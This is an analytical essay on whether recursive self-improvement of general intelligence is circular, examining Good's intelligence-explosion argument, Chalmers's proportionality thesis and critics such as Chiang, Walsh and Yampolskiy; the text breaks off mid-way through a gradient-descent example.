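# Can general intelligence increase general intelligence? The circularity problem

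## The claim, and why it looks circular

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial system helps produce a better version of itself, or a better successor, which then helps produce the next one, and the ability to improve grows along the way. The idea that each improvement might make the next one easier is among the oldest in artificial intelligence, according to the survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026). Its proponents often say that a general intelligence could raise its own general intelligence. Critics answer that this is circular, because the system would seem to need in advance what it is supposed to gain.

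"Circular" can refer to at least three different complaints here, which would have very different consequences if they were right. To tell them apart, we need the original claim and some idea of what "general intelligence" refers to.

### Good's argument

The best-known statement of the claim comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough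 to tell them how to keep it under control.

Better than what, though? If the machine outdoes people at design, it can design better machines than people can. It takes a further step to conclude that it can design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), fills the step in. Suppose that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. Then it is one of the machines that people are able to design. Since it designs better than they do, it can produce something better than the best machine within their reach, and therefore something better than itself. By similar reasoning the successor can outdo itself too, and so on down the line, as long as every machine in turn does what it is capable of. (There is a small gap even here. Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, while a large organisation would presumably build it. The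 step needs a machine that outdoes its actual designers, all of them together.)

Good had proposed a looser version six years earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once people have a machine that is "good enough", they can use it to design a better one, and the explosion follows. The 1965 definition specifies what counts as good enough by requiring the machine to surpass every human at every intellectual activity, including design.

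In both versions one machine designs another. Good mentioned self-improvement only in passing, while discussing a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that such a machine could still gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. Later restatements made self-improvement the central idea. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits Good with the proposal that machines would one day be "smart enough to make themselves smarter". This wording makes the same machine both the improver and the thing improved, which leaves it much more open to the charge of circularity than Good's own wording.

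### What "general intelligence" could mean

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad observes that Good's claim reads most naturally if there is one unambiguous concept of general intelligence and it applies to machines. Thorstad grants both assumptions for the sake of argument because his doubts concern how fast intelligence could grow. Anyone asking whether general intelligence can increase itself needs to be more cautious about granting them, because the answer may depend on what "intelligence" means.

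General intelligence is, loosely, the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task rather than just one. *General intelligence*, an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, gives the example that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Researchers have defined general intelligence more precisely in several ways, three of which matter here.

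The oldest notion of general intelligence comes from psychology. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. In the figures given by the LessWrong entry, students' scores in French and English correlated at 0.67, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A single score drawn from all the tests together correlated with French at 0.88. This common factor is called *g*. Some statisticians regard it as an artefact of the method, but the larger problem here is that *g* describes how people differ from one another. The entry compares it to a "Fly-Q" that ranks pigeons by how well they fly, which would be of little use to someone who wanted to know how birds fly at all.

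IQ has a related limitation, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): it places a person relative to a group whose average is fixed at 100. If everybody became equally better at solving problems overnight, the average on a freshly normed test would still be 100. For machines they wanted an absolute measure, and they arrived at a one-sentence definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In mathematical form it is

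Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit program. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes the measure as the agent's performance summed over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can use this definition as an exact test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the emphasis on many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to justify giving simple environments more weight.

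François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance on given tasks is the wrong measure of intelligence. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, engineers can give a system as much skill as they like, and the result reveals little about how it would cope with something new. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given what its makers built in, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. His favourite example is chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, whereas a chess program may owe its skill entirely to the general ability of the people who wrote it. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) fairly objects that such efficiency is surely one sign of intelligence, but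 probably not everything people mean by the word.

A system can improve on one of these measures without improving on another. Suppose a program needs a thousand practice matches to learn any new board game, and its engineers store ready-made strategies for five hundred games in its memory. The program can now achieve its goals in five hundred more environments, so it has improved on Legg and Hutter's measure. It still needs a thousand matches to learn any other game, so it hasn't improved on Chollet's. *g* can't be calculated for one program on its own, because it comes from the pattern of scores across a population of test-takers.

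### Doing tasks and improving at them

A second distinction applies to all three definitions. Task ability is how well a system performs a given range of tasks. Improving ability is how well a system can raise task ability, in itself or in another system. A football coach in his sixties may turn a mediocre team into a good one even though he is no longer fit enough to play, and many brilliant players make poor coaches.

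Good's argument uses the word "intelligence" for both the ability to create better systems and the abilities people care about. Chalmers rebuilds the argument without that word, using two separate capacities. The first, G, is a capacity such that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. The second, H, is a capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises. For example, G might be programming ability and H some specific reasoning ability. Chalmers concedes that intelligence may not fit both roles, since more intelligent systems need not be better designers.

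The same distinction separates ordinary self-improvement from the recursive kind. Someone who learns Italian by memorising twenty words a day improves her task ability, but her method stays the same. If she finds a better way of memorising and reaches thirty words a day, her improving ability has also risen, but only once. The process would be recursive if the better method helped her find a still better one, and so on. Many programs already improve themselves in the ordinary sense, for instance by playing thousands of games against themselves under a fixed learning rule. The argument about an intelligence explosion needs the recursive sense, and its present-day defenders tend to hedge it more than Good did. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the growing use of AI in AI research and claims only that this feedback loop might produce an explosion "under certain conditions".

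### Three charges of circularity

A circular argument assumes its conclusion in its premises or definitions. Suppose a man predicts that Anna will win Saturday's race because she is the best runner in it, and by "best runner" he means the one who will win on Saturday. He may be right, but he has given no reason to think so. The charge against Good is that he does the same. He defines the ultraintelligent machine as better than people at every intellectual activity, counts machine design among these activities, and then concludes that the machine would be better at machine design. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), compiled by Legg and Hutter, includes a definition of artificial general intelligence that assumes self-improvement even more directly, since it calls for a system that "can improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning". If the charge were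 right, Good's reasoning would give no grounds to expect an intelligence explosion, though one could still happen.

In a circular prerequisite, a thing must already exist before it can be produced, which is an obstacle in the world rather than a flaw in reasoning. For example, every employer wants a candidate with experience, but the only way to get experience is to be hired. Applied to machines, the objection is that raising general intelligence is an exceptionally hard and open-ended problem that only a general intelligence can solve, so a machine without general intelligence could never work its way up to it. A stronger version holds that even a machine with some general intelligence could not get more, because finding the improvement would take the greater intelligence that the improvement was meant to bring. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall writes in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that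 "bootstrap fallacy" has become a label for the claim that a machine could learn and improve itself indefinitely, and something like this objection lies behind the phrase. If the objection succeeded, it would prove much more than a flaw in Good's logic. On the weaker version, general intelligence in machines would have to come from outside them, presumably from people. On the stronger one, recursive self-improvement could not even begin, however anyone defined the terms.

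Checking one's own work raises another problem. Someone who believes that "accomodate" is the correct spelling can proofread her letter five times and find nothing wrong with it, because she is checking it against the same mistaken belief. A machine that rewrites part of itself faces a similar circularity, because it must judge whether the new version is better using the same general intelligence that it is trying to improve. If its judgement is flawed, it may keep changes that make the flaw worse and count them as progress. This objection, if correct, would show that the machine cannot tell its improvements from its mistakes, and so cannot guide a long series of changes towards greater intelligence. Nor could anyone else treat the machine's own assessment as evidence that it had become more intelligent. The objection would still leave open whether the machine can change itself, and whether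 some of those changes are improvements.

### People as evidence for both sides

Humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and both camps appeal to them. Good expected that people would instruct his machine much as they instruct a child, and Chalmers lists education among the ways people might enhance their own brains. On this side of the argument, the claim looks almost obvious. People run schools, and schooling makes other people more able, though how much and at what is a matter of evidence. So general intelligences already raise the ability of other general intelligences, and an adult who teaches herself statistics from a library book raises her own.

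The sceptic considers the same adult thirty years later. She has had general intelligence the whole time, along with libraries, teachers, and every reason to keep studying. Some people do learn how to learn, and finish their next course faster. But nobody has become a runaway genius through study, with each year's learning multiplying the speed of the next until they were far beyond the rest of humanity. If general intelligence could raise itself in the way Good's successors describe, one might expect at least one person in history to have managed it.

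The two observations are compatible because schooling bears on whether general intelligence can raise ability at all, while the absence of runaway geniuses bears on whether each increase helps produce the next. A pupil who has mastered algebra can do more than she could before, but this doesn't show whether she now needs fewer lessons to learn an unrelated subject, or how much of her progress came from her and how much from her teacher.

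## Whether the conclusion is built into the definition

If the intelligence explosion follows from Good's definition of his machine alone, evidence about schools, scholars or programs can't make it more or less likely. We therefore need to determine how much of his conclusion follows from the definition.

### Good's argument line by line

Good made his case in a couple of sentences. Spelled out, it goes like this:

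1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity (the definition).
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer of machines than any human.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself (the disputed step).
5. So can the machine that it designs, and so can every later one.
6. So once people have built an ultraintelligent machine, and as long as each machine uses its ability, machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

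Few people would dispute line 2, and line 3 follows from the first two. Chalmers had to add line 4 because a machine that is better than people at designing machines might still be unable to design one better than itself. Good makes the whole inference in the abstract of his paper with only the word "therefore".

There is also more than one way to be a better designer. A joiner may be better than all her rivals because she makes the same chair in half the time. Line 4 needs a stricter reading, in which the best machine that the ultraintelligent machine could design is better than the best that people could design. With that reading and Chalmers's assumption that people built the first ultraintelligent machine, line 4 follows.

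Line 5 still doesn't follow from the definition. Suppose every machine has a rating, and the best machine people could ever design would rate 100. They build it, and it turns out to be ultraintelligent. Since it designs better than they do, it can produce a machine that rates 110. Good's definition guarantees only that the 110 machine can also design better than people, which means producing something well above 100. Perhaps the best it can produce is another 110. It would still far surpass every human designer, so it would meet the definition, but the explosion would have ended after one step, from 100 to 110.

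Good's definition yields one round of improvement. Further rounds depend on whether better machines are also better designers than the machines that designed them, which Good never says. Without that claim, his conclusion doesn't follow. This is a problem for Good, but also for anyone who accuses him of assuming his conclusion, because the conclusion would follow if the definition already contained it.

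### Chiang's comparison with Anselm

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang objects to drawing even that much from a definition. His 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, likens the idea of machines making themselves ever smarter to an ontological argument, as The Mac Observer reports. The classic ontological argument comes from Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century theologian. He reasoned that God is the greatest being anyone can conceive of, and that a being that exists is greater than one that people merely imagine, so God must exist. Many readers have felt that something must be wrong here, because Anselm seems to derive a fact about the world from the meaning of a word. Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning could prove that a perfect island exists.

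The comparison fits line 3 rather well. A machine can outdo the best human designers in the strict sense only if there are possible machines better than any that people could design. A definition can't settle whether there are. Suppose we define a "superplayer" as someone who far surpasses every human at every board game. It follows that a superplayer far surpasses us at noughts and crosses. But a careful adult already plays that game perfectly, so the reasoning is valid but shows only that no superplayer could exist. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) makes the same point about checkers, which researchers have solved completely, so more intelligence would not improve on the solution.

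Machine design is probably not like noughts and crosses. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of possible intelligence, and that seems right. But this judgement is about evolution and the range of possible minds, so it goes beyond the definition.

In another respect the comparison is unfair to Good, because Anselm concludes that God exists, while Good concludes only that an explosion would follow if somebody built a certain machine. He treats building it as a research problem, which his definition doesn't settle. He writes in his abstract that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, or both. As a contribution toward that understanding, the paper offers a theory, which may be wrong, of how the brain stores memory and meaning.

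Chiang disputes the justification for expecting an intelligence explosion, but doesn't claim to have shown that one is impossible. Similarly, someone can reject Anselm's argument for God's existence and still believe in God. Kristian Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes Chiang as finding the idea "less plausible" the more one examines its hidden assumptions. The essay's subtitle, which appears in Locus' *Blinks* (2021), is the stronger claim that the singularity "will probably never come". The comparison with Anselm can't support that claim, because a bad argument for something is not evidence against it.

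Chiang also questions how far anyone could optimise a system for every possible situation, including ones it has never encountered. He grants that some improvement is presumably possible, but thinks an intelligence explosion requires essentially unlimited improvement. This requirement is too strong, because Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits, and his argument requires only enough rounds of improvement to take machines far beyond people.

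### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Line 6 describes intelligence as a quantity that can keep rising, like temperature, while line 1 refers to "all the intellectual activities", which sounds more like a list. James Fodor draws a similar distinction between two senses of "intelligence" in a critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments about superintelligent machines. The first is a bundle of separate skills covering more or less everything the human mind can do, from arithmetic to writing poetry and making friends. The second is a single power to reach goals, whatever they are, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition.

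An argument can go wrong by starting with one sense of "general intelligence" and finishing with the other. The same can happen with "wealth", which can mean everything a family owns, including its house, piano and savings, or only the money that earns more money. A family that owns more than any of its neighbours is wealthier in the first sense, but this doesn't show that its wealth will grow faster than theirs, because much of it may be in things that earn nothing, such as a piano.

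Fodor argues that there may be no single way to raise intelligence in the bundle sense, since the skills may be largely independent of one another. A machine could be better than people at improving AI systems and still find no common factor that would raise all the skills together. It could work on several skills at once, but this weakens the original argument, in which a single quantity drives its own increase. If only five of fifty skills help with machine design, improving the other forty-five does nothing to speed up the next round.

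The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) makes a related objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, which he calls the "meta-intelligence" argument. At the time, he expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth would follow. He argues that believers in runaway growth confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence at the task. If a program uses machine learning to get better at understanding texts or proving mathematical identities, we can't infer that it could also improve the learning algorithm. By 2016 deep learning had transformed speech recognition and computer vision, but the improvements to deep learning itself had come from human researchers, who made them with difficulty. Walsh sees the same thing in people, who find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to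 get better at learning in general.

Walsh's example of the confusion is a poor choice. He quotes a sentence in which Chalmers predicts that, if people produce AI by machine learning, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" soon afterwards. The "we" refers to the people who built the AI, so Chalmers isn't inferring that the program could rewrite its own algorithm. Walsh does reasonably question the word "soon", since progress on learning algorithms had been neither quick nor easy. His point that speech recognisers fail to improve deep learning isn't very telling either, because nobody built them to design anything. But his distinction is sound, and it applies directly to line 5, where Good needs each machine to be better at improving machines, not merely better.

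Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that a superintelligence is by definition superior to people in every domain, so it would also be superior in AI research. This is line 3 again. It is true only because of how he uses the word "superintelligence", so we can't infer from it whether a program that gets better at proving theorems will also get better at AI research. Yampolskiy seems to find the reply incomplete. He goes on to call this probably Walsh's strongest objection, because it remains speculative whether intelligence can improve in this way.

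### Why *g* isn't a dial

Psychology might seem to offer what the argument lacks. Perhaps *g* is the quantity that a machine would have to increase.

*g* summarises how people differ, and a pattern of differences isn't a part of anything. For example, among a few hundred models of car, those with better acceleration will tend to have better brakes, quieter cabins and more comfortable seats, mostly because they cost more. A statistician could extract a factor of general car quality from these figures and use it to make a decent guess about a car's brakes from its seats. But a mechanic couldn't adjust a car's general quality directly. He would have to replace the brakes, the seats and the engine one by one. *g* might reflect one underlying cause, or dozens of causes that often occur together, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone.

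Applying *g* to machines raises a further problem because, as Chalmers points out, correlations between human abilities need not hold in artificial systems. A person who can multiply six-digit numbers in her head is probably good at many other things, but a pocket calculator can do the same multiplication without being good at much else.

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander answers the charge that talk of an intelligence explosion treats intelligence as a pure essence. He accepts that intelligence is a bundle of abilities but sees no problem in this, because strength is a bundle too. To call the boxer Mike Tyson stronger than Alexander's grandmother is to say that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, a grip test and so on. These abilities usually go together, so the word "stronger" is useful, even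 if it doesn't clearly settle how Tyson compares with Arnold Schwarzenegger. Alexander argues that mental abilities go together about as closely. He gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands.

A bundle of this kind can also contribute to its own increase. Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Whoever opens it can take the steroids and become even stronger. This "strength explosion" is not paradoxical, and he thinks something similar has already happened with intelligence. People became clever enough to invent writing, which let them pass on knowledge and made later people more capable. Much later, they discovered that iodine supplements prevent a deficiency that lowers IQ.

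This is a good answer to the objection that intelligence increasing intelligence is incoherent, and Alexander is careful to claim no more than that. But his box contains only one dose. For strength to keep increasing, there would have to be many boxes, each with a tighter lid than the last, and each dose would have to make you strong enough to open the next box. The step from line 4 to line 5 has the same gap.

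It also matters how the increase comes about. People with strong arms usually have strong legs, but a man who does only biceps curls will not get stronger legs, whereas steroids act on all the muscles. So the correlation alone doesn't show that improving one ability will improve the others. Raising them together takes a common cause. For machines, Alexander proposes larger networks with more training data. GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 on a wide range of tasks, though OpenAI hadn't worked on those tasks one at a time. This is more useful evidence than *g* because engineers changed something and many abilities improved. It doesn't establish whether the ability to build better AI would improve too. Alexander suggests that such a system might one day outdo people at designing chips, which would allow still larger networks.

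### How Chalmers repairs the argument

Chalmers states the missing step as a premise. He uses "AI" for machine intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", where defeaters include disasters, a lack of motivation, and deliberate prevention.

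To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, meaning a way of producing intelligent systems that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent ones. Sexual reproduction doesn't qualify. It creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't obviously extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because programmers can nearly always improve a program.

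Chalmers admits that an extendible method leads to greater intelligence by definition, so anyone who uses one will get AI+. This looks at first like Anselm's trick again, but Chalmers says the only question is whether people will reach human-level AI by such a method, or by one that soon leads to such a method. This is an engineering question, and the answer could be no.

Critics have sometimes expected more of the extendible method than Chalmers needs. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. In a later reply, Chalmers agreed that a single method is unlikely to lead all the way to AI++. The method only has to get from AI to AI+, and a small extension is enough for that. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to come up with new methods.

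He needs the proportionality thesis to get from AI+ to AI++. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In the earlier example, the machine rated 110 was 10% better than its designer and was the best that designer could produce. If the thesis holds, the 110 machine can outdo its designer's best product by at least 10%, so it can produce a machine rated 121. That machine can produce one rated 133.1, and after 49 rounds the rating has risen more than a hundredfold.

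Chalmers also states the condition formally. Write G(x) for the rating of a system x, and G′(x) for the rating of the best system that x could create. The thesis then requires that, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b),

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

In the version of the story where progress stalled, a was the machine rated 110 and b the one rated 100, so the right-hand side was 1.1. Neither machine could create anything better than 110, so the left-hand side was 1 and the condition failed. The argument also requires that the first designer can create something better than itself, because otherwise there is no initial gain to multiply.

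G need not be intelligence, as long as it brings the capacities that people care about. That link can be indirect, which helps with Fodor's worry about separate skills. A better designer need not have more of those capacities itself if it can create systems that do. In Chalmers's example, there is no particular reason to think that brilliant designers would be happy, but they might be good at designing happy systems.

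Chalmers also allows a proponent to restrict the inequality to one type of system and to a limited number of rounds, perhaps a hundred, if that many would be enough to reach AI++.

### Does the repaired argument beg the question?

The repaired argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all its premises has to accept the conclusion. An argument is circular, or begs the question, when nobody would have reason to accept one of the premises without already accepting the conclusion. A valid argument need not have this fault. If the museum closes on Mondays and today is Monday, it follows that the museum is closed, but you can look up the opening hours without first going to check the doors.

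The proportionality thesis passes this test. It could be true without an intelligence explosion happening, for instance if nobody built AI+ or if governments stopped the research. It could also be false even if machines far surpassed us by other means. Chalmers thinks speed and numbers alone might produce something close to AI++. The thesis is a claim about how two quantities vary together, so researchers could in principle measure both and find that it fails.

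The definitions could still make the conclusion trivial. If a "defeater" were anything that prevents an intelligence explosion, Chalmers would be claiming only that there will be an explosion unless something prevents it. To avoid this, he restricts the word to things that stop a system from using a capacity it has. He admits that the boundary is blurry. For example, a shortage of computer chips might stop a machine from using its ability to build a better one, or might mean that it never had the ability.

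The choice of scale is more troublesome. Walsh observes that exponential growth on one scale of intelligence is linear on a logarithmic one, and Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure. A proponent who chose whichever scale made the proportionality thesis true would again be proving the thesis by definition. To prevent this, Chalmers would allow only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of how intelligent things are. This is reasonable but vague, and our intuitions about systems hundreds of times more intelligent than people are unlikely to be much use.

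Walsh also makes a more direct accusation of circularity against some proponents of an intelligence explosion, who say that human intelligence is a special threshold because only humans can design new intelligence. He writes that this "supposes its conclusion" because it assumes we are intelligent enough to design something that could set off an explosion. He is right about anyone who gives no further argument, but Chalmers gives separate reasons for thinking that people could produce AI and then improve on it. These reasons may be unpersuasive, but they don't presuppose an explosion.

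Chalmers reports a parody that shows how little the form of Good's argument proves. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested applying Good's reasoning to education. A superteacher would be someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone will believe this. We don't know how to train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The argument is weak for these reasons, not because it is circular. Chalmers also suspects that the limits of the human brain would bring diminishing returns. A defender of Good would have to show that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects.

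So the argument depends on an empirical premise, for which Chalmers has offered little evidence. He thinks that a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to an increase of well over 10% in the next generation. Thorstad observes that this only restates the thesis. The charge of begging the question would be fair if Chalmers said nothing more, but he adds an example. He suggests that the difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance.

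Thorstad objects to this example on several grounds. It is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, and a sceptic can agree that returns were high then. The example also substitutes design capacity for intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. Chalmers's version with G allows one to speak only of design capacity, but then Turing's achievement suggests that his design capacity was enormously greater than an average person's, not slightly greater, and it is unclear whether the machines he designed could design anything at all.

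Chalmers has since called the proportionality thesis the key issue, and was a little disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on it. He admits he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. The Turing example compares two designers at one moment, but the thesis is about a series of designers, each designed by the one before. To test the thesis, researchers would need to know how capable each system in such a series is and how capable a system it could build.

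## Whether it takes general intelligence to produce general intelligence

Every series of designers must start with one that no earlier member designed. According to the objection of the circular prerequisite, that first designer must already have general intelligence. The objection claims that general intelligence is necessary to produce general intelligence. It might not be sufficient, since a system could have general intelligence and still be unable to use it to get more. Evidence about whether it is necessary may have little bearing on whether it is sufficient.

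### A series needs only a starting point

The phrase "general intelligence increases general intelligence" can describe a series of different systems, but because it repeats the same noun, it sounds as if something had to exist before itself. Suppose a system that exists in January produces a better one by February, which produces a better one still by March. The February system depends on the January one, but not the other way around. The process would be circular only if the January system needed the February one to do its work.

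Spinoza dealt with a similar puzzle in the seventeenth century. Forging iron takes a hammer, but a hammer must itself be forged, which takes another hammer. One could "prove" in this way that nobody has ever forged anything. In fact, people began with their hands and what they found in nature, made crude tools with great effort, and used those to make better ones more easily. Spinoza thought the intellect acquires its tools in the same way.

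A series still needs a starting point from outside. Someone must have made the first hammer without a hammer. But the starting point can be much cruder than what follows, as long as it is good enough to produce the next member. An objector who accepts this has to say how good the starting point must be. The stronger version of the objection is that you must already have a given level of intelligence to produce it. If so, no series could rise, wherever it began.

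### Whether a cause can give more than it has

The stronger version has a precedent in Descartes's *Meditations* (1641), where he took it as obvious that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself. He used this to argue that his idea of an infinite God could only have come from God. By "reality" he meant something more technical than intelligence, but both claims draw their appeal from the idea that you can't get out more than somebody put in.

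Critics offered Descartes a counterexample in which sun, rain and earth produce flies despite being lifeless. Descartes answered that in that case sun, rain and earth couldn't be the whole cause. Flies actually come from eggs, but his reply shows that whenever an effect seems to exceed its cause, a defender of the principle can add a further cause to make up the difference.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sketches a proof that, informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as that agent. Suppose a program can't solve some problem X, but rewrites its own code and then can. The original program did the rewriting, so the rewriting could count as part of solving X. But then the original program could solve X after all, which contradicts the assumption.

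The proof depends on two senses of "can": what someone is able to do now, and what she might do after learning. A woman who knows no Italian can't read Dante today, though she could after three years of lessons. In the second sense she can read him already, just as a newborn can do calculus. In the first sense, learning changes what she can do, and there is no contradiction. The proof doesn't rule out a program improving in this first sense, which is the one that matters here. Yampolskiy doesn't rely much on the proof. He lists it among several obstacles and describes it as an open question whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one.

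Yampolskiy reports a more exact limit, from Matt Mahoney, on how much information a program can gain by repeatedly rewriting itself. If the program gets no outside input, the first version and the number n are enough to specify the nth version, because running the first version for long enough produces it. So the nth version contains at most about log₂ n bits more than the first. After a million rounds, the increase is at most about 20 bits, less than it takes to store three letters of ordinary text.

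Information isn't the same as ability, so this result doesn't prove Descartes's principle, although it looks like a mathematical version of it. A quite short program could play perfect chess by following every possible continuation to the end, though it would take absurdly long to choose a move. A file of a billion random digits contains far more information and can't play at all. Few useful programs are sealed, and even for one that is, the result implies only that it couldn't discover facts such as the height of Everest. It leaves open whether the program could get much better at working things out.

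The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used this last fact in a 1952 paper that asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. An editor's introduction to Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) links the question to the argument from design, a traditional argument for God's existence that assumes no machine can show more design than its designer put in. Ashby replied that a machine can if its designer builds it to use information from its own experience, and that its true designer is then the person together with the environment.

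Ashby's 1956 paper begins by arguing that good ideas are easy to generate. A child who doodles for long enough will eventually write down a correct equation of trigonometry. Ashby calculates that, in a suitable code, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce one such equation over a hundred thousand times a second, but they produce every kind of nonsense just as often. The child becomes a mathematician by no longer writing the wrong equations. If intelligence is largely a matter of selection, as this example suggests, one can follow Ashby's method and combine a random source with a device that rejects whatever doesn't work.

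Ashby expects a critic to object that the device can select only what its designer made it to select. He replies that a medieval engineer could have argued in the same way that no machine worked by a man can give out more work than the man puts in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running, because his muscles supply only a little of the energy and the coal supplies the rest. Selection can also work in two stages, as when a gardener picks a sieve and the sieve separates the stones from the soil.

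Ashby also gives a numerical example. He chooses which of two plumbers to call, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits because 2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000. His one-bit choice has brought about a 15.6-bit selection by his secretary.

The example is a little less impressive than it looks, because the secretary isn't judging 50,000 plumbers. Somebody else compiled the directory and put it in alphabetical order, just as somebody or something other than the stoker made the coal. In each case the amplifier draws on a source that its user need not match or even understand. Descartes could accept this by counting the coal, the directory and the environment as parts of the total cause. His principle would still hold, but it would no longer be an obstacle to amplifying intelligence,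 because no part of the total cause has to be as intelligent as the result.

Ashby had built a modest machine of this kind, the Homeostat. It consisted of four connected boxes with needles that were supposed to stay in the centre. If a bystander changed the settings and the needles drifted, the machine tried new settings from a random table of about 300,000 combinations until the needles settled. Ashby hadn't worked out in advance which settings would work. But this task was much simpler than playing chess, and he knew that random search can take impossibly long. If a problem has a thousand components with a hundred possibilities each, trying every combination at one per second would take about 10^1993 years. Judging each component separately would require only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day. So variation and selection can achieve a great deal, but mainly where partial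 success is recognisable.

### Evolution and gradient descent

Ashby saw the "closest formal similarity" between his method and Darwinian selection. Darwinian selection is the best counterexample to the claim that only general intelligence can produce general intelligence. Offspring differ slightly from their parents, and those whose differences help them survive tend to leave more offspring. Over more than three billion years, this process led from single-celled organisms to people who can prove theorems. Neither the first organisms nor the process had general intelligence, and at no stage did a parent design a cleverer child. A defender of the claim could reply that some intelligence guided evolution, but would need a reason to think so other than the claim itself.

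Evolution produced general intelligence without having it, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that this cannot happen. It doesn't show that producing general intelligence is easy, because evolution used vast numbers of organisms and an enormous amount of time. Nor does our existence show that success was likely, because any species that wonders about the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded.

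Evolution's progress is still puzzling. Hall points out that as organisms become more complicated, they can change in more ways, and most of those changes make them worse. By this reasoning, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. He infers that the genetic system has some way of keeping the search for improvements manageable, since small genetic changes so often lead to useful changes in the body. He suggests that if researchers found out how it does this, they might be able to do the same in software. The inference seems fair, though Hall doesn't identify the mechanism.

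A modern counterexample comes from neural networks, which are programs with a large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers usually start with random values and train the network by gradient descent. The computer gives the network an example, measures the error in its answer, and calculates how to change each number slightly to reduce that error. It makes these changes, then repeats the process with the next example.

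Here is the procedure with only one adjustable number, w. Suppose the program estimates the rent of a flat, in hundreds of pounds, by multiplying the number of rooms by w. At first w is 2, so the program estimates 6 for a three-room flat. The actual rent is 12, and the squared error is 36. The rule is

new w = old w − rate × slope,

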